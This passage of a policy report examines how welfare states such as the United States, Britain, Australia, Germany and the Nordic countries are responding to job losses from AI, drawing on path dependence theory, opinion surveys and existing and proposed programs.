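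Reusing old programs could also leave out the people whom AI harms first. Where early evidence points to any harm, it suggests that the harm comes more from firms hiring fewer young people than from firms dismissing existing staff. Severance pay and short-time work only help people who already have a job, and unemployment insurance generally requires a record of contributions. A 22-year-old who never gets a first job at the insurance company may qualify for none of these programs. Protection could therefore shrink even if governments cut no programs, which would be a clear case of drift.

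The strongest evidence against the theory would be countries with very different programs adopting the same new one and keeping it. For example, if the United States, Germany and Sweden all replaced unemployment insurance with a guaranteed income and still had it ten years later, their earlier choices would have mattered much less than Pierson supposes. It would also count against the theory if the size of a country's job losses predicted its choice of policy and its existing programs did not. An emergency measure that soon ends would prove little either way, and so would a new name for a benefit that the same office pays to the same people.

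### Does the theory only explain the past?

Critics can fairly object that path dependence is too easy to find. If a policy survives, a scholar can credit increasing returns, and if it changes, the scholar can say that something must have weakened them. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the idea now covers almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. Pierson admits that it is hard to test because there are few countries and many possible causes, and he thinks political scientists should be more modest about prediction in general.

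Nobody can forecast the final share in the urn before the first draw, but anyone who looks inside after 1,000 draws can forecast it closely. Similarly, the theory can't predict which countries will invent a new response to AI, but it does predict that programs with expensive systems, many beneficiaries and other institutions built around them will be hard to replace. Researchers can measure these features now, before governments act, and later check whether the forecast was right.

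Mahoney and Thelen predict which kind of change will occur from whether a policy's defenders can block changes to it and how much freedom people have in interpreting and enforcing its rules.

| | Little freedom in applying the rules | Much freedom in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering: new rules beside old ones | Drift: same rules, different effect |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement: new rules replace old ones | Conversion: old rules serve new ends |

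This idea can be tested. For example, if strong unions can veto cuts to dismissal protection and the law leaves little room for interpretation, the prediction is that a government that wants more flexibility for firms adopting AI will leave the law in place and create a new type of contract alongside it. Outright repeal would count against the prediction.

The pandemic gives only modest support to the idea that how policies change depends on who can block changes and how much freedom officials have. Denmark and the Netherlands both usually have coalition governments, in which several parties can block a change, yet Denmark added to its old scheme while the Netherlands suspended its own. Perhaps the emergency weakened the usual vetoes, or perhaps the Dutch scheme had few defenders. Both explanations are plausible, but either is easy to come up with once the outcome is known. To avoid the same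 problem with AI, researchers would have to judge, before the laws change, who can block what and how much freedom officials have.

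## Do voters in different welfare states want different protection from AI?

In surveys, people in generous welfare states are less eager for new protection than people elsewhere. But people who fear for their own jobs want fairly similar things wherever they live, including some that are not part of any country's tradition. These findings only partly support the idea that path dependence shapes voters' opinions as well as governments' choices. Under that idea, Danes who fear losing their jobs to AI would want more of what Denmark already provides, and Americans would want more of the American mix.

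### Dividing 100 points

In *Dealing with Technological Change*, Busemeyer and Tober (2023) analyzed a 2020 OECD survey of 24,676 people in 24 countries. Respondents divided 100 points among five uses of a hypothetical government fund to help with technological change. On average they gave 22 points to education for young people, 22 to a basic income for everyone, 21 to retraining adults, 18 to more generous benefits for people facing job loss and 17 to subsidies for the hardest-hit firms. Because the points were limited, respondents couldn't fully back every use, but we can't tell from their answers how much they want the government to spend in total.

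Respondents also rated their chances of losing their job within five years to a machine, to someone working through an internet platform or because of weak technological skills. Those who felt most at risk gave about three more points to benefits than those who felt safest, about two more to subsidies and one more to basic income. They took these points from education and retraining, probably because people who lose their jobs need money for rent right away, whereas training helps later and only if it leads to a job. The shift is small, however, and both groups would still have spent most of the fund in the same way.

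Preferences varied more between countries among people who felt safe than among those who felt at risk. Busemeyer and Tober used their model to compare a country with Turkey's unemployment benefits, the lowest in the data, to one with Denmark's, the highest. Among people who felt safest, the model predicted that those in the country with Turkey's benefits would give about four more points to benefits and three fewer to retraining. It predicted almost no difference between the countries among people who felt most at risk.

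Their explanation is that people want basic insurance first and training second. Danes who feel safe in their jobs can take the insurance for granted and favor training, but Turks cannot, so they favor cash even if they do not particularly fear technology. Danes who expect to lose their jobs also see cash as urgent. Fear therefore changes priorities more in Denmark than in Turkey, and makes them about the same in both countries.

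Even generous benefits may not reassure someone who expects a long spell without work. A single German on a low wage keeps 59% of previous income after a year of unemployment but only 23% after two.

National differences are smaller among more fearful respondents, but the survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether countries are converging over time. They would converge only if many more people came to feel at risk. Gingrich and Wu similarly found that threatened workers wanted compensation wherever they lived, but this adds little evidence because they also used the OECD's 2020 survey.

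### Other evidence from before ChatGPT

*Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation* (Kurer and Häusermann, 2022) reports similar results from a separate 2018 survey of eight western European countries, two from each of four types of welfare state. Workers put the chance that a machine or software would take over their job within ten years at 23% on average, and customer service clerks put it at 38%. Those who saw more risk were more likely to want higher unemployment benefits, but no more likely to want spending on education or on getting the long-term unemployed back to work. The link with benefits was positive in all eight countries, though not statistically significant in every one. Among workers who felt threatened, the highly educated were no keener on education spending than the less educated.

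Busemeyer and Sahm (2022), in *Social Investment, Redistribution or Basic Income?*, measured how easily machines could do the work in each person's occupation, so their results don't depend on whether people know they are at risk. People in riskier occupations were more likely to support redistribution. They were less likely to support training for the unemployed, on at least one of the two risk measures, and no more likely overall to support a basic income. In the survey question, the money for training would come out of unemployment benefits, which probably made training look less attractive.

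Busemeyer and Sahm found that people in risky occupations were more likely than others to favor a basic income in countries where social spending was low, but less likely where it was high. This seems to contradict the 100-point exercise, because here risk did not make people's wishes more alike across countries.

### Fear of AI in 27 countries

Chueri (2026) is the first study to compare how fear of AI in particular relates to support for policies across many countries. It uses the OECD's 2024 survey of more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, who said how likely they thought it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job or job opportunities within five years.

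About 35% considered this likely or very likely, and the share was nearly the same at every level of education. In Kurer and Häusermann's earlier data, by contrast, people with more education and higher incomes felt safer. Countries differed much more than education groups. About 20% of people in Austria and Estonia expected AI to take their job, compared with over 50% in Turkey and South Korea.

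Respondents also rated several policies, including a robot tax, which is a tax on the use of labor-replacing technology. Most current proposals for such a tax include software. The table shows Chueri's estimates of support, adjusted for education, income, contract type, sex and age.

| Policy | Support among people who fear losing their job to AI | Support among others |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | About 60% | About 47% |
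| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Adult training | About 53% | Over 60% |
| Higher unemployment benefits | About half | About half, slightly lower |

Fearful people are much more supportive of robot taxes than other people, somewhat more supportive of basic income and hardly more supportive of unemployment benefits. They are less supportive of training, although more than half still back it. Chueri suggests that training appeals more to people thinking about society in general than to those who need help soon.

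Earlier studies found a stronger link between fear and support for benefits, but the difference may reflect changes in the survey questions more than any effect of AI on what frightened workers want. Busemeyer and Tober's survey did not offer the option of taxing or slowing down technology, so fearful respondents could only choose among ways of spending money. Chueri points out that there are no older data on support for the newer policies. *Meeting the Coming Wave (2026)*, a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, also cites several recent studies in which citizens had views on the pace and direction of technological change, as well as on compensation for people who lose out.

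The 2024 results also leave out some of the people most likely to need help. Thomas's *Socio‑economic risks in a changing world* reports that the OECD asked only people with jobs about losing their own job. The comparison therefore excludes graduates who can't find a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors.

### Demand where welfare is already generous

Chueri then tested whether the link between fear and support for a policy depends on how much a country spends on social programs as a share of its economy. Where spending is high, fearful people are less supportive of expanding unemployment benefits or introducing a basic income. The pattern is weaker for training. Chueri found no such pattern for robot taxes and concluded that fearful people across the OECD strongly support them, whatever their country's welfare system.

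This agrees with Busemeyer and Sahm but again seems to conflict with Busemeyer and Tober, who found that fear increased the priority of benefits most in countries with generous welfare states. Both results can be true because they measure different things. A frightened Dane who has to choose between cash and training may choose cash, yet see little need to raise benefits that are already high.

Chueri calls the pattern negative feedback, meaning that an existing policy reduces demand for more of it. People may still strongly defend a good benefit without wanting a bigger one, so weak demand for expansion in Denmark is compatible with Denmark staying on its path. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that voters keep liberal welfare states on their path, since fearful people in low-spending countries want the kind of protection their governments have kept small. Support for robot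 taxes fits that idea least. Hardly anyone has experienced such a tax, so support for it cannot come from attachment to an existing program.

Social spending is a crude measure of institutions, though. It includes pensions and health care, so a country with many retired people can spend a lot and still offer little to a dismissed clerk. The replacement rates that Busemeyer and Tober used are closer to what the clerk would receive, but they don't cover dismissal rules or works councils either.

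The OECD's *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth* lists country figures from the same 2024 survey, and these show a clearer divide. They cover all respondents, not only the fearful.

| Country | Type of economy | Retraining | More generous benefits | Basic income | Robot tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | 75% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
| Britain | Liberal | 77% | 57% | 63% | 55% |
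| France | In between | 74% | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Italy | In between | 72% | 58% | 53% | 40% |
| Germany | Coordinated | 71% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Finland | Coordinated | 71% | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Denmark | Coordinated | 65% | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Average of 27 countries | | 74% | 58% | 54% | 46% |

Retraining is the most popular of these four policies in all 27 countries. Opinion on robot taxes varies much more, and it closely follows Hall and Soskice's division between liberal and coordinated economies. Support was higher in each of the four liberal economies surveyed than in any of the eight coordinated ones. The lowest support among the liberal economies was 53%, in Canada, and the highest among the coordinated ones was 48%, in Finland.

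These figures also cast doubt on the claim that fearful people support robot taxes strongly everywhere. If a quarter of Danes feared for their jobs and 60% of that group backed the tax, only 12% of other Danes could back it, given national support of 24%. It seems more likely that fearful Danes support the tax less than fearful Americans do. Chueri could have missed this difference because the test used social spending, and some high-spending countries, such as France and Finland, have average or higher support for the tax.

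Danes gave below-average support to nearly every policy on the list, so they may simply be slower to say they support things. But that can't fully explain why Americans were 35 points ahead of Danes on robot taxes and only 10 points ahead on retraining. A Norwegian union official told Lloyd and Payne that a good welfare state makes robots easier to accept, which may be a better explanation. Support for the tax was only 36% in Norway.

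The OECD asked about a tax on "robots and/or technology companies," so some respondents may have wanted to tax large American firms more without wanting to slow automation.

Welfare regimes do not reliably predict whom people hold responsible for dealing with the harms of new technology. Busemeyer reports in *Digitalization and the welfare state* that in 2020 about 87% of respondents thought employers should deal with its harmful side effects, and 85% thought the government should. Views on workers' own responsibility varied more between countries, but the differences did not match welfare regimes. Danes were among the most likely to say that individual workers should be responsible and Finns were the least likely, with Americans, Canadians and the Irish in the middle.

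### Protecting work or depending on it less

Most existing welfare programs are designed on the assumption that people will soon find another job. Chueri argues that AI makes this less certain and could therefore start a political conflict over whether work should remain the main way people get an income.

One side would protect work by taxing or restricting technology that replaces people, and perhaps by having the state guarantee a job to anyone who can't find one. The other side would make people less dependent on work, through a basic income or unemployment benefits with few conditions. This second approach takes decommodification further than any welfare state in Esping-Andersen's study did.

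The best predictor of which side someone takes seems to be their opinion of people on benefits. Respondents who thought many recipients don't deserve their benefits were more likely to support robot taxes and training, and less likely to support unemployment benefits and basic income. People on lower incomes were more likely to favor benefits and basic income, while those on higher incomes leaned toward training. Income made no significant difference to support for robot taxes, which suggests such a tax could attract both rich and poor voters. Women were less likely than men to support robot taxes.

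It is doubtful that this amounts to a conflict yet. People who fear AI more tend to be more supportive of both robot taxes and basic income, and Chueri accepts that the same person may want both. The survey did not ask respondents to choose between a protected job and an income without one. Support for a robot tax is also a poor measure of support for protecting jobs, because a government could spend the revenue on a basic income.

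A poll that asked people to choose between a job and a basic income suggests that many would choose the job. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026), a *TIME* newsletter, reports that the poll of just over 1,000 people from 60 countries found widespread doubts about basic income. The poll averaged fewer than 20 people per country, too few to show whether Germans and Americans would choose differently.

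### Self-interest and other motives

All of these surveys show correlations. Someone who already distrusts technology companies may both expect AI to take their job and want to tax its makers, without either view causing the other. Experiments can test for a causal effect by changing people's experience of AI and then asking which policies they want.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain used generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk and improved their opinion of the technology, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Fear for their own jobs can't explain this, so they may have been thinking about other people's jobs.

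If concern for others matters this much, studies that compare people who fear for their own jobs with everyone else will miss part of AI's effect on public opinion, because many people who feel safe still expect others to lose work. Thomas reports that 68% of respondents in the OECD's 2024 survey expected AI to raise unemployment, about twice the share of workers who expected it to take their own job.

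The experiment ran in mid-2023, when few workplaces relied on AI. The researchers said in the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* that self-interest may matter more as it becomes clearer who wins and who loses. Even the 2024 survey is now old. The Independent's *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* reported in May 2026 that over half of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment.

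### From opinion to law

Survey respondents can support a policy without having to pay for it. The OECD told respondents to keep in mind what the measures might cost, but gave them no prices. *Smarter social protection for stronger social protection*, by Frey and Thomas, reports that when a question did include a price, only 38% would pay an extra 2% of their income for better health care, the most popular choice. Fewer would pay it for unemployment support. Yet *Demanding social protection for growth and economic security*, by Frey, reports that 72% wanted their government to do more for their economic security, ranging from 53% in Denmark to 90% in Chile.

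The people with the strongest demands may also have little influence. Kurer and Häusermann found that workers, mainly those with fewer skills, were slightly less likely to vote if they felt threatened by automation. They concluded that such workers were too few and too weakly mobilized to stop governments from moving toward education and training. If fear of AI has since spread, including among graduates, the group that feels threatened is now larger and probably votes at a higher rate.

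Fear could still discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy (2026)* describes experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Participants shown AI as replacing jobs reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI than those shown it as creating jobs.

Parties have so far offered these voters little choice on AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by observing that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue in rich democracies. AI also competes with immigration and the cost of living for attention.

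Politicians and voters may also want different protections. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI (2025)* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which 76% of local policymakers supported retraining people at risk from automation, nearly the same share as among the American public in 2024. But 58% of the officials opposed a basic income, while 57% of the public supported one. The questions and dates differ, and local officials don't set national welfare policy. Still, retraining is the option American officials and voters most clearly agree on, and across the OECD it is the one that loses support among people who expect AI to take their jobs.

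## How are the United States, Britain and other liberal economies responding?

If Hall and Soskice and Esping-Andersen are right about liberal economies, these countries would respond to AI by keeping employers free to dismiss people, paying modest benefits (often only to those who can prove need), and leaving workers to retrain as individuals. Unions would have little say over the AI systems a firm buys.

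The laws in force in late 2026 mostly fit this description, although Britain and Australia depart from it in places. American proposals go much further than current law. Brookings notes that AI's economic effects were barely on the US policy agenda until 2026.

### Unemployment insurance in the United States

A dismissed American clerk's main protection is unemployment insurance, which the federal government and the states run together and employers fund through a payroll tax. People who lose a job through no fault of their own receive part of their old wage for a limited time, as long as they earned enough over roughly the previous year and keep looking for work. Each state sets the earnings requirement, the size of the benefit and how long it lasts.

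Suppose the clerk earned $50,000 a year, or $12,500 a quarter. Alabama averages the two highest-paid quarters and divides by 26, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), which gives $481 a week, half the clerk's pay. But Alabama caps benefits at $275 a week, and 14 weeks of that comes to $3,850, about what the clerk earned in four weeks. Washington State's formula also replaces about half of pay, but its maximum is $1,152 a week, according to NELP (2026), a workers' advocacy group. The clerk could draw the full $481 a week there for 26 weeks, or about $12,500 in total.

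Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but 16 pay for fewer, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* A separate program can add 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment, but its triggers work badly, and CBPP found that it was not active anywhere. Congress has instead temporarily extended benefits nine times, most recently during the pandemic.

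Only about one in four unemployed Americans receives state unemployment benefits. NELP's figures for February 2026 show 1.85 million recipients and 7.57 million unemployed people. The share varies by state, from about 9% in Kentucky to nearly 59% in Minnesota in 2024, according to NELP's *Boosting Economic Resilience* (2025). The report estimates that 2.4 million more people would have received benefits if every state had matched Minnesota.

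Some of the others do not qualify, and some never apply. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from a Washington think tank, cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75% of potentially eligible people had not applied. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) applied each state's rules to survey data from 1996 to 2016 and found higher take-up, with between 45% and 88% of eligible people claiming, depending on the state. The two sources cover different years and probably define eligibility differently, so it is unclear how many eligible people do not claim.

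According to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, U.S. unemployment insurance excludes almost all entry-level workers, because they lack an earnings record, and usually excludes the self-employed. This gap matters a great deal if AI mainly reduces hiring, since about 1.2 million Americans earned a bachelor's degree in 2024.

The weaker labor market of 2025 was a mild test of unemployment insurance. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, yet the number of people collecting benefits there fell by 12.8%. In Virginia, where the federal government had laid off many workers, the number rose by 27%. NELP blames restrictive state rules for the weak response in places like Florida. Those rules are probably part of the explanation, but unemployment can also rise because firms stop hiring, and people looking for a first job cannot claim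 benefits in any state.

The program's finances are an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call drift. The federal unemployment tax applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's annual pay, a limit unchanged since 1983, according to EY (2026). At the usual net rate of 0.6%, an employer pays the same $42 a year for the clerk earning $50,000 as for a part-timer earning $7,000. States levy their own taxes to pay for regular benefits, and Alabama's applies only to the first $8,000 of annual pay.

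### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has tried before to help workers who lost their jobs to a specific economic change. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by imports, partly to win union support for lower tariffs. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's previous wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during training.

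At first, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the government received 26 applications in more than six years and approved none of them. Congress loosened this requirement in 1974, and the program then covered 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Under Ronald Reagan, Congress cut the allowances and officials became stricter. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years.

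In 2009 Congress opened Trade Adjustment Assistance to service workers and added wage insurance for people over 50, which covered up to $10,000 of the gap between their old and new pay. About 280,000 workers qualified in 2010, the most since 1980. The program then became part of disputes over trade deals, and Congress let it lapse in 2022. It now serves only people approved before the lapse.

Researchers disagree about how much the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program helped the workers it reached. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants earned less than other unemployed workers while they trained and had almost caught up after four years. It estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But people who chose the program may have had worse prospects to begin with, and the study period included the Great Recession.

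The economist Benjamin Hyman found a better comparison in the way the Labor Department assigned applications to investigators. Some investigators approved far more applications than others did in the same industry, so whether a worker got help was partly luck. Hyman estimated that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 during training. The gains faded in states where training was short.

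Wage insurance also did well. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% over the first two years, but this effect then disappeared. It also raised total earnings over four years by $18,000. The government got back more in revenue than it spent.

In an essay on AI, Solon and Gramm argue that past adjustment programs did little for the workers they served and raised costs for everyone else. Their claim fits the 2012 evaluation better than the later studies. The program's more serious failure was reaching so few people. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

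The program's low reach also weakened its political support. Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 election punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition where officials had turned down a larger share of applicants. Unions called the program "burial insurance" and cared more about preventing job losses, while business groups thought it wasteful. The program is therefore a good example of the weak policy feedback that Galvin describes.

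A similar program for AI may work less well than the evidence suggests. Retraining helps only if employers still want the new skill a few years later, and wage insurance helps only people who can find another job. It would also be harder to prove that AI caused a particular layoff than it was with imports.

### American laws in force

Since March 2025, New York State has asked large employers, on the form they file before mass layoffs, whether automation or AI was a reason. After nearly a year, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed the form had said yes. AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but companies also had little to gain from admitting that it was a reason.

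A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many workers they laid off and how many jobs they left unfilled because of AI. The count of unfilled jobs would be more useful if the harm falls on applicants, but it would be even harder to check because employers don't issue dismissal notices for jobs they never advertised.

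US federal action has mostly concerned training. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and use existing funds for retraining. Since July 2026, Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students, have also covered job-training courses as short as eight weeks. The 2025 budget law that made this change also cut food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026), Darrell West of Brookings said the Trump administration had cut programs that help workers gain new skills.

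Some states have made unemployment benefits more generous. Michigan's maximum will rise to $614 a week in January 2027, and from 2028 it will follow consumer prices, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2025). But since July 2026, Michigan claimants have had to record three job-search activities a week instead of one. After the federal layoffs, Virginia's legislature voted to add $48 a week to benefits. Neither increase is specific to AI, which helps the clerk, who does not have to prove what caused the layoff.

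State laws about AI at work mostly regulate how employers use it to judge people. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and has banned uses that discriminate. These rules do not stop an insurer, for example, from replacing its clerks with AI. Illinois does ban using AI in place of college teachers and therapists, but such bans cover only a few occupations. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

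Private organizations are also filling some of the gap, as one would expect in a liberal economy. Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* describes a $500 million fund that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, launched in 2026 to help workers through the transition, with partners including Bank of America and Anthropic. The fund would amount to $500 per person if a million people lost their jobs.

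### American proposals

In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Robert Litan presents a costed plan to insure workers against disruption from AI. In 2001, he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance that would replace half of a displaced worker's lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the job loss. A clerk who went from a job paying $50,000 to one paying $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Covering a million such clerks would cost the government $5 billion a year, before counting the taxes they paid in their new jobs. The subsidy starts only when someone takes a new job, so it rewards a quick return to work but does not help people who cannot find work.

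A second proposal, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The think tank explains the approach in its earlier history of trade assistance. The proposal recommends first trying to prevent layoffs by giving workers more bargaining power and removing tax incentives to replace them with machines. It recommends making most help for those who still lose their jobs available whatever the cause, because it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI far more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

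Speed matters as much as generosity in this approach, because many workers on the trade program waited months or years for help. The government could list occupations at high risk from AI and automatically treat anyone laid off from them as eligible. A claims clerk would then need only a job title and a layoff notice. Help could also start before a layoff, for workers who want to change careers or firms willing to move them to other work. Equitable Growth accepts that this would also help some people who would have lost their jobs even without AI, because the trade program put so much effort into screening out ineligible workers that it missed many of those it was meant to help.

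*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions and other worker organizations run unemployment funds alongside the state ones. If a worker chose a certified union fund, their payroll contributions would go to it. If they lost their job, the fund would pay their unemployment benefit, help with the job search and arrange retraining. Employers, workers and the federal government would contribute. Union-run funds already exist in some Nordic countries, where they give people a reason to join a union, and the plan aims to rebuild American union membership in the same way.

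This is layering, since the state funds would remain. The plan's weakness is that a union often represents people who do similar work. If AI displaced many clerks at once, a clerks' fund would face a surge of claims just as it lost contributors, and would depend on transfers from the state or federal government. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the plan, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

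Conservatives tend to favor reorganizing existing programs. *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute op-ed in the New York Post, proposes merging 70 small and medium-sized safety-net programs, which spend over $115 billion a year, into one grant that states could use for retraining, relocation or other needs. It opposes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to permanently revive a pandemic benefit for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. That benefit had an improper-payment rate of 36%, so the objection is serious, though a program built in advance could check claims better than one that states had to set up in weeks.

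A block grant lets states act without waiting for Congress, but the total is fixed. If a state gave displaced clerks more, it would have less for the poor people whom the 70 programs now serve, and the pressure on the grant would be greatest when unemployment was high. The United States turned cash welfare for families into a block grant in 1996. The basic grant has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year, and inflation has since removed roughly half its value.

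The table compares these plans with two others for people who do not qualify for unemployment insurance or might never find work again. Equitable Growth describes a modest weekly allowance for jobseekers, including new graduates. *Resilient by Design* combines longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI with an income guarantee in case joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

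| Proposal | Who would run or receive it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Litan | Workers whom AI disrupts | American adjustment programs |
| Equitable Growth's plan | Displaced workers, mostly whatever the cause | American unemployment insurance and trade assistance |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Unions, beside state funds | Nordic unemployment funds |
| Block grant | States, within a fixed budget | The American welfare reform of 1996 |
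| Wyden | People outside unemployment insurance | The American pandemic program |
| Jobseeker's allowance | Newcomers and the self-employed | Basic unemployment benefits in Britain and Australia |
| *Resilient by Design* | Displaced workers, then everyone if joblessness lasts | American trade assistance, plus a new income guarantee |

Most of these extend something the United States already does or has done, as path dependence predicts. The boldest ideas concern who owns AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50% of each AI company's stock, which would go into a public fund. Garekar reported in June 2026 that President Trump was also preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders. A Republican president considering public ownership does not fit the liberal model, but the report described planned discussions, not legislation.

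### Britain

Britain applies the same unemployment benefit rules nationwide, but the payments are low. Someone with a sufficient contribution record can claim Jobseeker's Allowance, which pays people aged 25 and over £95.55 a week in 2026–27 for up to six months. That would replace about 18% of the pay of a clerk who earned £28,000 a year, compared with 29% for the clerk in Alabama, though the British benefit lasts longer.

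The means-tested alternative, Universal Credit, pays a single person of that age £424.90 a month and can add help with rent and children. It has no time limit and requires no work record, so a graduate who has never had a job can claim it. But a clerk with more than £16,000 in savings gets nothing, and a partner's earnings can also reduce the payment to zero. Britain therefore protects new entrants better than the United States does, but a middle-income clerk with savings may lose almost all their income. Britain did not replace its pandemic furlough scheme with a permanent one.

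The British government's response to AI has focused on information and training. In January 2026 it announced an AI and Future of Work Unit to monitor how AI affects jobs and advise ministers on when to act, with help from a panel that includes businesses and unions. The unit doesn't pay benefits and has no power over employers. Its value depends on whether ministers act on its findings, though regular monitoring could at least shorten the delay between a rise in layoffs and a response.

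The British government raised its target for training workers in AI skills from 7.5 million to 10 million people by 2030. It works with companies such as Google and Microsoft to offer free online courses to any adult, and it counted about a million completed courses in roughly the first six months. Many of the courses are short introductions to using AI tools. These may help a clerk do more at work but are unlikely to prepare someone for a different occupation. The number of completed courses also does not show whether anyone kept or found a job.

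Britain departs most from the liberal pattern in employment law. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 will protect employees against unfair dismissal after six months in a job, instead of two years. Since April 2026, employers who fail to consult staff properly before large redundancies can owe each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, twice the previous maximum. These changes make hasty dismissals riskier for employers but do not give workers a veto. An insurer, for example, may still make clerks redundant because AI does their work, provided it follows a fair procedure.

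### Australia

Australia has no contributory unemployment insurance. Its JobSeeker Payment is a flat, means-tested benefit of about A$400 a week for a single person without children, roughly a fifth of average full-time pay. Esping-Andersen's liberal label fits this benefit better than it fits Australian workplaces, where national awards set minimum pay and conditions for whole industries and occupations. Once employers have decided to make a major change, such as introducing new technology, the awards also require them to consult workers about it.

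In 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. The bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, apologized and offered to let the workers stay.

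The union won partly because the system did not do the job well enough, and the union's case would have been weaker if the system had worked better. Consultation also starts only after the employer has decided, whereas a German works council can often negotiate earlier. Even so, workers had a forum where they could challenge the bank's figures, and this saved jobs that an American bank could have cut without having to explain why.

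### American unions with bargaining power

A few American unions do bargain over technology. Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract with the studios set rules on AI. Studios could still use AI, but they could not require writers to use it and had to tell them if any material they received came from it. Text written by AI also did not count as source material, so a studio could not generate a rough script and pay a writer the lower fee for rewriting someone else's work.

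Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won stronger limits on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment and requires staffing agreements for other new machinery. The contract is a brake in Brookings's sense and covers an entire industry.

Both unions bargain with an employers' association rather than with one company at a time, which is normal in Germany but rare in the United States. A studio or port operator that accepts limits on technology therefore has little reason to fear that a domestic rival will avoid them. Both unions can also stop work that employers cannot easily move or give to someone else. Better AI could weaken the writers' position more than the dockworkers', because it is much easier to produce a script without union members than to unload a ship without them.

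Other unions have won narrower protections. The Communications Workers of America negotiated safeguards that include transparency about automated surveillance, and journalists at Politico won an arbitration case that forced its owner to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. National Nurses United is demanding a veto over any technology that affects patient care but has not won one. These protections require a union contract, and an American insurer whose clerks have none can introduce AI without consulting them.

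## How are Germany, the Nordic countries and the European Union responding?

Germany and the Nordic countries are all coordinated market economies, but their institutions make different responses to AI likely. German firms will probably negotiate with works councils before introducing AI and retrain their existing employees, with the state paying part of the cost. Nordic governments, employers and unions are likely to be more willing to let jobs disappear and to support the workers who lose them with benefits and training for different jobs.

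Both predictions have held fairly well so far, largely because these countries are relying on existing laws and organizations. The European Union has added rules on how employers may use AI, but it has little money for people who lose their jobs.

### German works councils and AI

A German insurer that plans to use AI for claims must inform its works council at the planning stage. If the system could track how individual clerks perform, the insurer also needs the council's agreement. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, accepts that the agreement requirement generally applies to AI, because it covers any system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. Software that records which clerk handled which claim would therefore need the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation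 board with members from both sides and a neutral chair.

The council has less power over job cuts. When an insurer plans large cuts, the council can insist on negotiations and a compensation plan, but it cannot forbid the cuts. It can still use its say over the software to bargain. For example, it might accept a new system more readily if the insurer rules out dismissals for two years.

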